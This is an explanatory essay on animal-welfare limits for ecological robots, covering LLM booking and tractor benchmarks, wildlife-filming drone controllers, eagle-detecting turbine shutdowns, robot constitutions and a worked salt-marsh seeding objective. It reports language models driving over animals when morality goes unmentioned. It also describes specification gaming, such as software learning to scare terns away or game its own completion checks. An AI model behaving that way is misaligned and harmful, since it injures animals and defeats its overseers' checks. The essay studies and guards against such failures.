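What a model does can differ from what it writes about ethics. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026), ten models booked outings for customers who did not mention animal welfare. Choosing at random would have avoided animal exploitation 65% of the time, and no model did better. The test was hard by design, because the harmful outing always matched the customer's request best. When the system prompt described a travel company that cares about animals, the rate of harmless bookings rose by 17 to 77 percentage points. The models avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. They did better on activities whose welfare problems had received more publicity, so a robot that relies on such a model may do worse at protecting animals that get little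 attention, such as newts.

The test closest to a working robot is *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), in which nine models directed tractors harvesting corn on a simulated farm. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it, which used no extra fuel, or swerve, which usually used 2 units. The tractors had more fuel than they needed. One of two briefings told the models that their score included their morality, without defining it, and the other left this out. The table gives the share of encounters in which the model drove over the animal, for the eight models with comparable results.

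| Model | Morality mentioned | Morality not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The models almost never hit rocks, which damaged the tractor, so they understood the controls. All nine drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, by between 0.6 and 24.5 percentage points. An ecological robot should do the opposite. The result also contrasts with Jotautaitė and colleagues' writing tests, in which models often justified harm to farmed animals but refused to justify harm to other animals.

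The farm was a text game, and some models described it as one in their reasoning. The instructions also stated that tractors flatten animals "for free", which may have encouraged the models to treat the animals as harmless obstacles. But real robots need operating instructions too, and removing four lines about driving, none of which mentioned animals, cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate from 39% to about 4% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 18% to about 3%.

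Naming the animals in the briefing worked better than appealing to morality in general. When the briefing listed the treatment of animals as part of the score, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both drove over fewer than 1% of the animals. An operator who uses a language model to judge a robot's actions should name the animals in the model's instructions and retest the model whenever those instructions change, even if the edit only affects steering.

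## How are limits on disturbance built into working robots?

An instruction such as "avoid the animals" must be turned into a distance, a speed or a decision to stop before it can change how a robot moves. Some engineers write these limits directly into the steering software. Others use software that watches the animals and warns a pilot, or that shuts the machine down when a protected animal comes near. Automatic shutdown is the only one of these methods that researchers have tested by comparing animal deaths with and without it.

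### A drone that zooms in instead of flying closer

Pueyo, Caballero and colleagues (2025), in *CineWild*, describe a *model-predictive controller* for drones that film wildlife. Every 0.4 seconds, this kind of controller uses a model of the drone's motion to predict the next two seconds, searches for the sequence of commands with the lowest total cost, and carries out only the first command before calculating again. The oyster-surveying vehicle described earlier works in a similar way, but its cost function ignores animals. CineWild's has two parts:

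total cost = welfare cost + filming cost

The filming penalty rises when the animal drifts from its intended place in the picture or when the drone films it from the wrong angle. The welfare penalty rises when the drone is close to the animal, is near the edge of the animal's field of view, or accelerates hard, which makes the rotors louder.

Two hard constraints also create no-fly zones. The drone may never come closer to the animal than a safe distance, dₛ. It also may not enter the animal's field of view when it is within a longer distance, dᵥ.

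Outside the no-fly zones, closeness is a soft penalty. If d is the drone's distance from the animal and dₐ is the "acoustic distance", within which its noise may disturb the animal, the proximity cost is:

- between dₛ and dₐ: w × [k × (d − dₐ)² + 1]
- beyond dₐ: w × e^(−0.5(d − dₐ))

The weights w and k set how much closeness matters. For example, if the acoustic distance is 20 metres and both weights are 1, the penalty is 26 at 15 metres, 1 at 20 metres and 0.37 at 22 metres. Because the penalty keeps falling beyond 20 metres, it favours keeping the drone somewhat farther away than that.

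The controller also operates the zoom, so it can keep the animal large in the picture while the drone backs away. To test this, Pueyo and colleagues simulated a giraffe walking across a savanna, with a safe distance of 5 metres and an acoustic distance of 20 metres. The drone started 13 to 15 metres behind the giraffe and had to film it from behind, from the side, and then in close-up. They compared CineWild with the ordinary filming controller it is based on, and with a version of that controller that had a hard 20-metre limit but no other welfare terms. They ran each one ten times.

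| | CineWild | Ordinary controller | Ordinary controller with a hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time closer than 20 m | 15% | 100% | 22% |
| Time within 1 m of the limit | 10% | – | 91% |
| Average distance | 23.5 m | 10.9 m | 19.8 m |
| Average focal length (zoom) | 71 mm | 35 mm | 55 mm |
| Average error in viewing angle | 27° | 11° | 27° |

CineWild spent most of its 15% backing away at the start. The version with only a hard limit also backed away, but then moved along the boundary, because nothing in its cost function favoured going any farther. Staying that close would be risky around real animals, which sometimes flee from beyond the recommended distance, as one group of gulls did in the Wadden Sea.

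CineWild's main disadvantage was slower filming. It took 53 seconds to get close to the requested side view, compared with 19 seconds for the ordinary controller, because it had to fly a wider arc.

Pueyo and colleagues chose illustrative distances for this test to fit the simulated scene. They cite field research in which giraffes responded to drones flying below 60 metres and less than 100 metres away horizontally, so CineWild's drone, at its average distance of 23.5 metres, would probably have disturbed a real giraffe. Keeping an animal the same size in the picture requires focal length to increase in proportion to distance, so filming from 100 metres would take about 4.3 times the focal length. The close-up, which used up to 155 millimetres, would need a lens of roughly 660 millimetres, which a small drone may not be able to carry.

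The test did not include animals' responses either, so the 15% figure measures how well the controller kept to a chosen distance, not how much it disturbed a giraffe.

The acoustic distance mattered more than the proximity weight in the test. When the team varied the weight w from 5 to 45, the share of time the drone spent too close changed by less than two percentage points. When they changed the acoustic distance to 10 or 30 metres, the drone moved to the new distance and adjusted its zoom. An engineer using this controller can therefore spend less effort tuning the weight than they would with impact measures, but depends heavily on an ecologist for the right distance.

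### Staying out of sight

A distance limit alone does not keep a drone out of an animal's sight. In a second simulation, the requested shot was a view of a tiger's face from 10 metres. This was outside the 8-metre acoustic distance, so the hard distance limit never came into play. The controller with that limit spent 75% of the time in the tiger's field of view, about the same as the ordinary controller. CineWild spent 2.5% of the time there. It filmed from the side until the requested shot moved back to 15 metres, beyond the 12 metres within which it had to avoid being seen, and then flew round to the front.

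This result depends on a very narrow idea of what a tiger can see. The controller treats the animal's eye as a camera, whose horizontal field of view is:

field of view = 2 × arctan(sensor width ÷ (2 × focal length))

The chosen values of 23.76 and 35 millimetres give a simulated visual field of 37.5°. Pueyo and colleagues acknowledge that a tiger's visual field exceeds 180°, so a drone outside the simulated field would still be visible to a real tiger. Their formula can't represent a field of 180° or more, which also rules out animals with nearly all-round vision. They leave those species to future work.

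The animal can also break the constraint by turning its head, so even a hard constraint against flying into its view can't guarantee that the drone stays out of sight. When the simulated tiger suddenly turned to face the drone, CineWild took an average of 10.7 seconds to get out of view again. In 71% of the steps during this recovery, the controller found no movement that satisfied all its limits, so it used a simple backup rule and moved left.

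Li (2021), in *Some Problems of Deployment and Navigation of Civilian Aerial Drones*, uses *motion camouflage*. If a drone stays on the line between an animal and a fixed point in the landscape, the animal always sees it in the same direction, so the drone doesn't seem to move sideways. Li's controller is designed to keep changes in this direction small for a group of animals at once. Li tested it only in simulation. The controller would not reduce noise, which disturbed rhinos and elephants in the field.

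CineWild has run on real hardware, but not around wildlife. The team filmed a lion puppet indoors. The controller worked the zoom, but a human pilot carried out its flight commands, so the trial did not test autonomous flight. The team also switched off the hard constraint against entering the puppet's view because the room was too small. The trial showed that the software could locate the puppet and calculate the welfare costs fast enough to be useful.

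### Watching the herd for the pilot

A fixed distance can't take account of how nervous a particular herd is on a particular day. The system that Kline and colleagues built for filming herds measures this from the video. For each frame, it calculates a vigilance score:

S = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N) ÷ N

N is the number of animals the software has detected with enough confidence, and w is 1 for an animal with its head up and 0 for any other. The score is therefore the share of the herd that is on the alert. If three of eight zebras have their heads up, S is 0.375. (A table in the paper's appendix gives the 1 to running animals instead. A score based on running would give much less warning, since the herd would already be fleeing.)

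The pilot sets a threshold for the score. The display turns yellow when the score reaches half the threshold, and turns red with a chime when the score exceeds the threshold in three consecutive frames. If the score stays high for more than ten seconds, the display flashes. The pilot then decides whether to pause, retreat or carry on.

Kline and colleagues suggest a threshold of about 0.5 for herds used to people and about 0.2 for herds that are not, and used 0.3 in their own analysis. The same threshold is stricter for some herd sizes than for others. At 0.2, one raised head triggers the alarm in a herd of four, but it takes two in a herd of nine.

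Adjusting the threshold also involves a judgement about the animals' welfare. Mothers with young raise their heads more often even when no drone is near, so a pilot may set a higher threshold to avoid constant alarms. The alarm would then go off later for the animals that disturbance could harm most.

The software has to be quick to be useful. With a graphics processor, it needs 23.8 milliseconds per frame, less than the 33 milliseconds between frames of ordinary video. Without one, it needs almost a second, so it can check only every fortieth frame. Three checks in a row then take a few seconds, which is still short compared with the warnings the researchers found.

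The software was tested on recordings of seven past missions, flown 15 to 25 metres above the ground. The herd fled in four of them, 22, 38, 53 and 91 seconds after the score first crossed the threshold, an average of 51 seconds. Even 22 seconds would give a pilot time to stop.

Warning times from missions in which animals fled don't measure how often the alarm would sound falsely. Animals raise their heads for many reasons, and the model that classifies behaviour is reported to be only 70% accurate for raised heads. A pilot who hears too many false alarms may start to ignore the alarm.

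Kline and colleagues also estimated what would happen if pilots paused or retreated for five seconds after each alert. In their estimate, the average time that animals spent reacting badly fell from 14 seconds per mission to 1, and the share of usable video rose from 71.9% to 82.8%. This improvement comes from what the researchers assumed, because the zebras in the old footage couldn't react to a simulated pilot. The researchers say that only field trials can show whether an early pause prevents a herd from fleeing or merely delays it.

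They plan to connect the score to the controls so that the drone approaches more slowly as vigilance rises. This would be a sensible way to react to a nervous herd, but the drone would approach fastest when few heads are up, even if the animals had their heads down only because they were hungry or used to drones. A speed limit that applies even to a calm herd would reduce this risk.

### Cameras that stop wind turbines

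Wind turbines aren't ecological robots, but some of them have the best-tested automatic limit on harm to wildlife. IdentiFlight is a camera system that looks for eagles and orders individual turbines to stop, which the industry calls *curtailment*. McClure, Rolek and colleagues (2022), in *Confirmation that eagle fatalities can be reduced by automated curtailment*, explain the rule used at a wind farm in Wyoming. It involves two imaginary cylinders around each turbine, whose sizes the operator adjusted in the first weeks. For most of the study:

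- If a bird was outside the outer cylinder (350 metres in radius and 400 metres high), the turbine kept running.
- If the bird was inside the inner cylinder (150 metres in radius and 200 metres high) and the software was at least 90% confident that it was an eagle, the turbine always stopped.
- Between the two, the software used the bird's speed and direction to estimate when it might hit the turbine, and ordered a stop if the time was too short. The limit was 10 seconds at first and later 15.

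The inner cylinder is a hard constraint, but it protects only birds that the software recognises as eagles.

McClure, Roleck and colleagues (2021), in *Eagle fatalities are reduced by automated curtailment of wind turbines*, first reported that the automated curtailment system had cut eagle deaths by 82%, with an interval of 75% to 89%. The study used a before-after-control-impact design, with a wind farm about 15 kilometres away, without the system, as the comparison site.

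Huso and Dalthorp (2023), in *Reanalysis indicates little evidence of reduction in eagle mortality rate*, objected that the original study compared four years before the cameras with only one year after, ignored how much deaths vary from year to year, relied too heavily on the neighbouring site, and left out seven of 42 reported deaths. They estimated a 50% reduction, with an interval from an 89% reduction to a 159% increase.

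By then, the original team had published the 2022 analysis, which added data and responded to earlier suggestions from colleagues. It estimates a reduction of 85%, with a much wider interval of 12% to 100%. McClure and colleagues accept that their first interval was too narrow, because it described the number of eagles that had died rather than the underlying death rate.

The new estimate rests on few birds. Searchers found 18 dead eagles at the wind farm in the four years before the cameras and two in the 16 months or so afterwards. At the comparison site they found seven and then four. After correcting for carcasses that searchers missed, the team estimated these death rates:

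| | Before (eagles a year) | After (eagles a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Wind farm with cameras | 4.48 | 1.54 |
| Comparison site | 1.84 | 3.92 |

To estimate what would have happened without the cameras, they assumed that deaths at both sites would have changed in the same proportion:

expected rate = 4.48 × (3.92 ÷ 1.84) ≈ 9.5 eagles a year

The actual rate of 1.54 is about 84% lower than that, close to the published figure. But if deaths would otherwise have stayed at 4.48, the reduction is 66%. A substantial part of the estimated benefit therefore comes from a rise in deaths at the comparison site that is based on four carcasses.

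McClure and colleagues reply in *Reanalysis ignores pertinent data, includes inappropriate observations* (2023) that the seven missing eagles didn't meet the study's criteria because they lay outside the search areas or were found by chance. They also object that Huso and Dalthorp's estimate leaves out the comparison site. The cameras probably saved eagles in Wyoming, but nobody can yet tell how many. Both sides want results from more places and years.

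False alarms reduce the electricity that turbines generate. The system often mistakes other large birds for eagles, and an earlier study found that only 29.5% of the birds it classified as eagles within 150 metres of a turbine then entered the space swept by the blades. An operator could generate more electricity by shrinking the cylinders, but the turbines might then stop too late for some eagles.

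An ecological robot can copy this rule only if stopping is safe. A lawnmower is harmless to a hedgehog once its blades stop, but a drone that stops in mid-air is still there and noisy. Its designers need to plan a retreat along a route that doesn't pass over other animals.

### Constitutions for robots

When a language model chooses a robot's tasks, people can also give it the robot's limits in words. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known early example, a Google DeepMind system that directed one-armed wheeled robots in four office buildings for seven months. One model described the scene in the robot's camera images, a second proposed tasks involving the objects there, and a further check accepted or rejected each proposal.

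Both the proposals and the check had to follow a *robot constitution*, a list of written rules. Some rules were adapted from the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, some described what the robot could physically do, and others covered safety. The Independent's *Google reveals new 'robot constitution'* quotes Google's summary that "no robot attempts tasks involving humans, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances".

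To test the constitution, the researchers set up five scenes containing things the robot should leave alone, including people, sharp items and lifelike toy animals. Only 5 of the 34 tasks that passed the check were safe when neither the proposals nor the check used the constitution, compared with 25 of 30 when both did. The results don't separate the toy animals from the other hazards, so the constitution may have worked better or worse for animals than these totals suggest.

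The check was less effective in ordinary scenes. Of 259 proposed tasks, 31 were unsuitable, and the check caught 17 of them. The other 14 were all tasks for remotely controlled robots, and the human operators refused to do them. Ahn and colleagues warn that a model may not follow its prompt, and they kept conventional safety controls and human supervisors.

This constitution would be too strict for an ecological robot that tags turtles, because such a robot can't avoid every task involving animals. It would also be too weak, because its rules govern which tasks the robot takes on and would not stop it from driving past a nest on the way to an approved task.

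Google DeepMind's later work has concentrated on testing whether models understand physical danger. The company released the first ASIMOV benchmark in 2025. Later that year, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version, which tests whether models can judge the risk of injury in written scenarios, respect the limits of a particular robot body, and notice danger developing in a video. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the second version draws on real injury scenarios from a US database of people treated in hospital.

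*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing working robots, reports that models tested on the benchmark understood danger better in text than in video, and that none reasoned adequately about the limits of a specific robot body. Small models that run on the robot also scored lower than large ones in data centres. This gap matters especially in ecology because a robot under water or in a remote forest may have no connection to a data centre.

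Google DeepMind introduced a newer test, ASIMOV-Agentic, with its Gemini Robotics 2 models on 30 July 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, explains that the test measures whether the model directing a robot refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is unsure. These abilities would be useful around wildlife, but the announcement discusses safety only for people. The model can detect a nearby person and stop the robot if they come too close, and the announcement mentions no equivalent for animals. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that stopping for people is a research feature and not a guaranteed safety system.

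Extending such a benchmark to wildlife would require scenarios with animals, the limits that apply at each site, and records of how machines injure animals. *ARC* points out that ASIMOV-Agentic doesn't settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site, and for wildlife those limits can change with the season, the species and the permit. Hospitals routinely record injuries to people, but the closest equivalent for animals may be a collection like the 370 reports of cut hedgehogs from Germany, in which the machine responsible is usually unknown.

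## What would a complete objective for one robot look like?

Suppose a conservation trust wants a drone to seed 40 hectares of salt marsh, coastal land that the tide floods. A colony of common terns nests at the centre. The marsh is hypothetical, and every number without a named source is illustrative. The drone's objective consists of a task, hard constraints, soft penalties and a stop rule.

### The task

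The drone's task is to increase the area covered by the right plants three years after seeding. A plot succeeds if each of five named species reaches at least half the cover it has in reference plots, which lie on natural marsh next door at the same height above the tide. The trust then subtracts the success it would have had anyway:

gain = share of seeded plots that succeed − share of unseeded plots that succeed

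If 70% of seeded plots and 45% of unseeded plots succeed, the gain is 25 percentage points, or 10 hectares across the site.

Each species has to pass separately because total cover can hide the scarcity of some species. In *Is saltmarsh restoration success constrained by matching natural environments or altered succession?*, Sullivan, Davy and colleagues (2017) found that six of the ten plant species they studied were less common in recently restored British marshes than in natural ones.

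The unseeded plots matter because marsh plants often arrive by themselves. *Small-scale Saltmarsh Restoration Methods Review* (Carter, Garbutt and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at Delfzijl in the Netherlands of sowing glasswort, a plant that colonises bare mud. The sown plots had more plants in the first year, but glasswort also spread naturally, and the difference had disappeared by the second year. If a drone had sown those plots, it would have looked successful when judged after one summer.

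Three years is a long time to wait for a score. If the software learns its routes in a simulator, the designer may want to add small rewards along the way, for example for moving closer to unseeded ground, but the software could then pursue those instead of the task. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) uses a remedy that Ng and colleagues proved in 1999. The extra reward doesn't change which policy is best if it has the form:

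F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Here φ(s) is the rating of state s, s and s′ are the states before and after an action, and γ is the discount factor. When γ is 1, a drone that flies back and forth loses on the return trip whatever it gained on the way out.

### Where and when the drone may not fly

From the day the first terns settle until the last young have left, the drone may not enter a circle with a radius of 200 metres around the colony's centre. The circle covers 12.6 hectares (π × 200² square metres), or 31% of the site.

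Velilla and colleagues recommend that drones stay 170 metres from the edge of a common tern colony. A circle with a 200-metre radius is large enough only if no nest is more than 30 metres from its centre. If the colony extended 60 metres from the centre, the radius would need to be 230 metres, and the circle would cover 42% of the marsh. The recommendation is based on camera drones, so a loaded seeding drone should stay farther away on its first flights.

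Someone has to redraw the circle every spring, because colonies move. In five years of annual counts on Long Island, New York, terns nested at between 10 and 33 salt-marsh sites a year, according to *Patterns of colony-site use and disuse in saltmarsh-nesting Common and Roseate terns* (2000).

The trust could seed inside the circle after the young have left, but the seed might wash away over the winter. Van Regteren, Colosimo and colleagues (2019), in *Limited seed retention during winter inhibits vegetation establishment in spring*, spread seed on some plots of a Dutch marsh in December and on others in March. Over the winter the plots lost about 11 millimetres of mud, and with it all the December seed, which lay in a layer about 1 millimetre thick. The March seed stayed, and many glasswort seedlings grew from it. The trust therefore plans to seed in March, before the terns return. Autumn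 seed might survive on a more sheltered marsh, which the trust could test on a few plots.

Seeding in March shifts some of the risk to other birds. Waders that have spent the winter on the marsh may by then be too hungry to fly away, so the drone has a daily time limit over each part of the marsh, whether or not any bird reacts. Late summer also carries risk. *Evaluating response distances to develop buffer zones for staging terns* (2019) describes tern flocks that gather on Cape Cod from July to September, and the drone must keep its distance from such flocks even though they have no nests.

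The drone also may not drop seed on the nesting ground at any time of year, because terns need some open ground and dense plants could drive them out.

### Penalties and the stop rule

Within these limits, some routes are still better than others. The planning software scores each one as:

score = H − 0.02 × noisy minutes − 0.01 × repeat passes − 0.05 × minutes near unfamiliar species

H is the predicted gain in hectares. A noisy minute is one in which birds could hear the drone above the wind and surf. A repeat pass is a second or later flight over the same ground on the same day. A species is unfamiliar if nobody has measured how it reacts to drones. Because every penalty is in hectares, an ecologist can see that ten noisy minutes count as much as 0.2 hectares of marsh, and can dispute that weighting.

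The stop rule takes over when the drone is unsure what it sees:

1. It stops dropping seed and flies back along the track it has just flown, where it met no animals.
2. It waits at least 200 metres from the colony, away from other birds, and sends its pictures to the operator.
3. If nobody answers within two minutes, it flies home and lands.

The drone may not move closer to get a better look. It follows the same steps if its two position sensors disagree, and goes straight home if it loses contact with the operator. If more than 10% of the terns take off, flights end for the day. Velilla and colleagues advise taking off more than 200 metres from a colony, and considering postponing the flight if oystercatchers, avocets or curlews are present, because their alarm can spread to other birds.

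A cautious stop rule will produce false alarms. If the drone checks 400 patches of ground per flight and needlessly flags one in 200 as uncertain, it will stop twice on an average flight. The operator will be tempted to make the software less cautious, so someone else should control that setting.

### A limit on harm or a price for it

The trust also wants to limit the total harm from a season's flights. In the constrained form, the objective is:

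maximise E[H], subject to E[K] ≤ 0.5

K is the number of tern nests lost because of the drone in a season, and E is again the average. The alternative is a single weighted sum:

maximise v × E[H] − w × E[K]

Here v is the number of points awarded for each hectare gained, and w is the number deducted for each nest lost. The table compares three plans with w set at 10. The last plan would break the exclusion rule, but the comparison assumes the designer forgot to include that rule.

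| Plan | Hectares gained | Nests lost | Score if v = 1 | Score if v = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed in March only | 20 | 0.1 | 19 | 99 |
| Seed in March, fill gaps outside the circle in May | 24 | 0.4 | 20 | 116 |
| Seed in March, fill gaps everywhere in May | 30 | 3 | 0 | 120 |

With one point per hectare, the weighted sum selects the middle plan. If a funder raises the reward to five points, it selects the last plan, under which the terns lose another 2.6 nests. The constrained form rejects the last plan however many points a hectare earns, and selects the middle one in both cases.

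Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, point out that sometimes no fixed penalty gives the right answer. Suppose the middle plan gained only 20.9 hectares. It would still be the best plan within the limit, but with v at 1, the last plan would score highest at any penalty below about 3.4 points per nest, and the first plan would score highest at any higher penalty.

They prove the same for the smooth problem of minimizing cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε. The answer is x = arcsin ε. If a penalty of c × sin x replaces the limit, the best x is π/2 when c is below 1, which breaks the limit, and 0 when c is above 1, which makes cos x larger than the limit requires.

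With three plans, the trust can reject any that exceed the limit and choose the best of the rest. Software that searches millions of routes can instead adjust the penalty according to the predicted harm as it trains, much as Overman and Bayati's method does after each action. Ramirez and colleagues tried this on a small classification task with a target of 70%. The adjustable penalty reached the target at 15 of 20 settings, while none of 20 fixed penalties did. The researchers acknowledge that a system can meet a limit in training and still break it in use, so the trust should set its limit below the harm it could accept.

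Unlike a penalty, a limit also lets the software accept more harm for a tiny gain, as long as it stays within the limit. If the middle plan gained only 20.1 hectares, the software would still choose it with only the limit in place, losing an extra 0.3 nests on average to gain 0.1 hectares. Keeping the limit but also subtracting one hectare from the score for each expected nest loss would make the software choose the first plan.

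### Rare disasters and quiet records

A rare disaster may barely change an average. Audubon reports that in May 2021 a drone crashed on a nesting island in California's Bolsa Chica reserve, and about 3,000 elegant terns abandoned some 1,500 nests. The US aviation authority's app for drone pilots showed the reserve as open airspace, so the trust's drone shouldn't take its no-fly zones from such a map.

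Suppose one plan has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a crash that empties 1,500 nests, and another has a 15% chance of losing a single nest. Both lose 0.15 nests on average and pass the limit of 0.5. A *chance constraint* limits the probability of a bad outcome instead of its average:

P(more than 10 nests lost in a season) ≤ 1 in 100,000

The first plan now fails and the second passes. The trust needs both kinds of limit, because a plan that lost ten nests every year would satisfy this chance constraint.

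A chance constraint can also cover the drone's position. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) train software so that the probability of staying in a permitted area throughout a run is at least 1 − δ. They note that a strict enough limit on the average penalty can also guarantee this, but the two constraints aren't equivalent. After training in simulation, their software steered a real Crazyflie, a very small drone, between waypoints without collisions, although some assumptions behind their proofs did not hold in that experiment.

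The trust has to check what a stated probability refers to. If the drone has a 1% chance of entering the circle on each flight, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 independent flights. A guarantee can also be an average over many places, as in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026). A planner that is 99% safe on average could fail 10% of the time at a tenth of sites and never fail elsewhere, and the tern marsh could be one of the sites where it fails.

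Now suppose the drone completes 100 flights and nobody sees it disturb a tern. If p is the chance of a disturbance on each flight, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 3%. A true rate of about 3% is therefore still compatible with the record at 95% confidence, and would mean three disturbances in an average 100 flights. Medical researchers call the shortcut the *rule of three*:

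upper limit = 3 ÷ number of trials without an event

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule of three for samples larger than 30. To show that the rate is below 1%, the trust would need 300 flights without a disturbance, and for 0.1% it would need 3,000.

Even these figures hold only if flights are independent and alike. *Measuring behavioral responses of sea turtles, saltwater crocodiles, and crested terns* reports three drone flights at 50 metres over the same colony of crested terns. All 246 birds took off on one day, nine of 128 on another, and one of 172 on a third. If the trust made its 100 flights on five days, and the terns were either calm or nervous for a whole day, the record would count as only about five trials and be consistent with a disturbance rate as high as 45%. If observers noticed only half of the disturbances, even 100 independent flights would be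 consistent with a rate as high as 6%, instead of 3%.

No realistic number of test flights can show that a crash like the one at Bolsa Chica is rare enough, so the trust has to protect the colony by keeping the drone at a distance. A drone that loses power 50 metres up while flying at 5 metres per second lands about 16 metres farther on, ignoring wind and drag, so it can't hit the colony if it loses power outside the circle. A drone with faulty navigation could reach the colony in under a minute, so the drone also needs a separate device that cuts the motors if it enters the circle.

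### Ways to obey the words and miss the point

Every part of this objective is open to *specification gaming*, in which software satisfies the wording of an objective without achieving its purpose. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that is rewarded for covering users, so it hovers near them while its battery runs dangerously low. The problem can continue after training, and *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tests trained language models for it in eight settings.

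*AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that the designer has to change the reward if it favours the wrong behaviour, but if the reward is reasonable and the surroundings leave a loophole, the designer has to close the loophole instead. Both faults appear below.

| The objective | How to satisfy it and miss the point | The check |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in plant cover | Seed ground that plants are about to colonise anyway | Someone else draws lots for the unseeded plots before seeding |
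| Match the reference plots | Choose a poor piece of natural marsh as the reference | An independent ecologist chooses the reference plots first |
| Success in survey plots | Seed those plots thickly and neglect the rest | Surveyors choose their plots after seeding and keep them secret |
| Stay outside the circle | Fly for hours at 201 metres | A microphone at the colony's edge and a daily limit on drone noise |
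| Stay out while terns nest | Scare the terns away before they settle | Count nests every year, and stop flights if the colony shrinks or disappears |
| Keep predicted losses below 0.5 nests | Use an optimistic prediction | A reviewer compares predictions with nest counts |
| End flights if 10% take off | Point the camera elsewhere | Fixed cameras at the colony; a flight without footage counts as a disturbance |
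| Break off when unsure | Become more confident without becoming more accurate | Hidden test pictures, including species the software has never seen |
| Keep each flight short | Make more flights or add a second drone | One limit for the whole season and all operators |

Scaring the terns away early would be the worst of these, because it would improve almost every other figure. Without a colony, there would be no circle to avoid and no nests to lose, and the drone could fly over another 12.6 hectares in May. The software could learn to do this without being designed to harm terns, if it found that flights near the centre in late March led to higher scores later.

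Most of the checks use information that the drone doesn't produce. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) warns that an agent's own judgment that it has finished is a proxy it can exploit, and that more capable agents do so more effectively. Plant cover determines whether the drone has succeeded, so the drone's own software shouldn't measure it.

### Who sets the limits, and when to leave the drone at home

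The operator shouldn't set the limits, because it gains from looser ones. In this illustration, the public authority that issues the permit sets the circle, the dates and the limits on nest losses, with advice from a tern ecologist. The trust sets the plant target and publishes the weights for noise, repeat passes and unfamiliar species. The operator chooses routes within those rules.

An independent reviewer receives the flight logs, footage and nest counts each autumn and can ground the drone at any time. The US Geological Survey already does this kind of outside monitoring, counting nesting birds for a large marsh restoration in San Francisco Bay. According to its *Monitoring Nesting Waterbirds for the South Bay Salt Pond Restoration Project*, more than 90% of the bay's Forster's tern nests are on islands in managed ponds. Turning those ponds into marsh could eliminate the terns' nesting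 places even if no machine ever frightened the birds.

The reviewer can tighten a limit immediately, but only the authority can loosen one, and it has to publish its reasons. A hundred flights without incident would not be reason enough. Ramirez and colleagues point out that raising a stated limit is a visible change, whereas lowering a penalty can look like routine tuning.

The trust should include not flying at all among the plans it compares. Not flying is the best choice in several situations, such as when plants are arriving anyway, as they did at Delfzijl. Petra Dankers, who leads that project, says in EcoShape's *Experiment with salt marsh construction near Delfzijl successful* that wind and currents bring enough seed. *Restoration creation and management of saltmarshes* recommends introducing plants where natural colonisation is slow or absent. The trust should therefore watch the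 bare ground for a year or two before it hires a drone.

The marsh may also have enough seed but lack something else. *Coastal wetlands can be saved from sea level rise* describes a site where researchers changed the pattern of tidal flooding. Marsh plants covered about 0.2% of the ground there in November 2017 and 45% in December 2020.

People may be able to do the work with less risk than the robot. The Great Barrier Reef Foundation advises comparing drones with manual methods on safety, effectiveness and cost before choosing. A few people with sacks of seed could cover the ground nearest the colony in March, when no terns are there, although they too would have to keep away from wintering waders.

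The trust also shouldn't fly the drone if it can't pay for the nest counts, the fixed cameras and the unseeded plots. Without them, nobody could tell whether the drone had helped the marsh or stayed within its limits.
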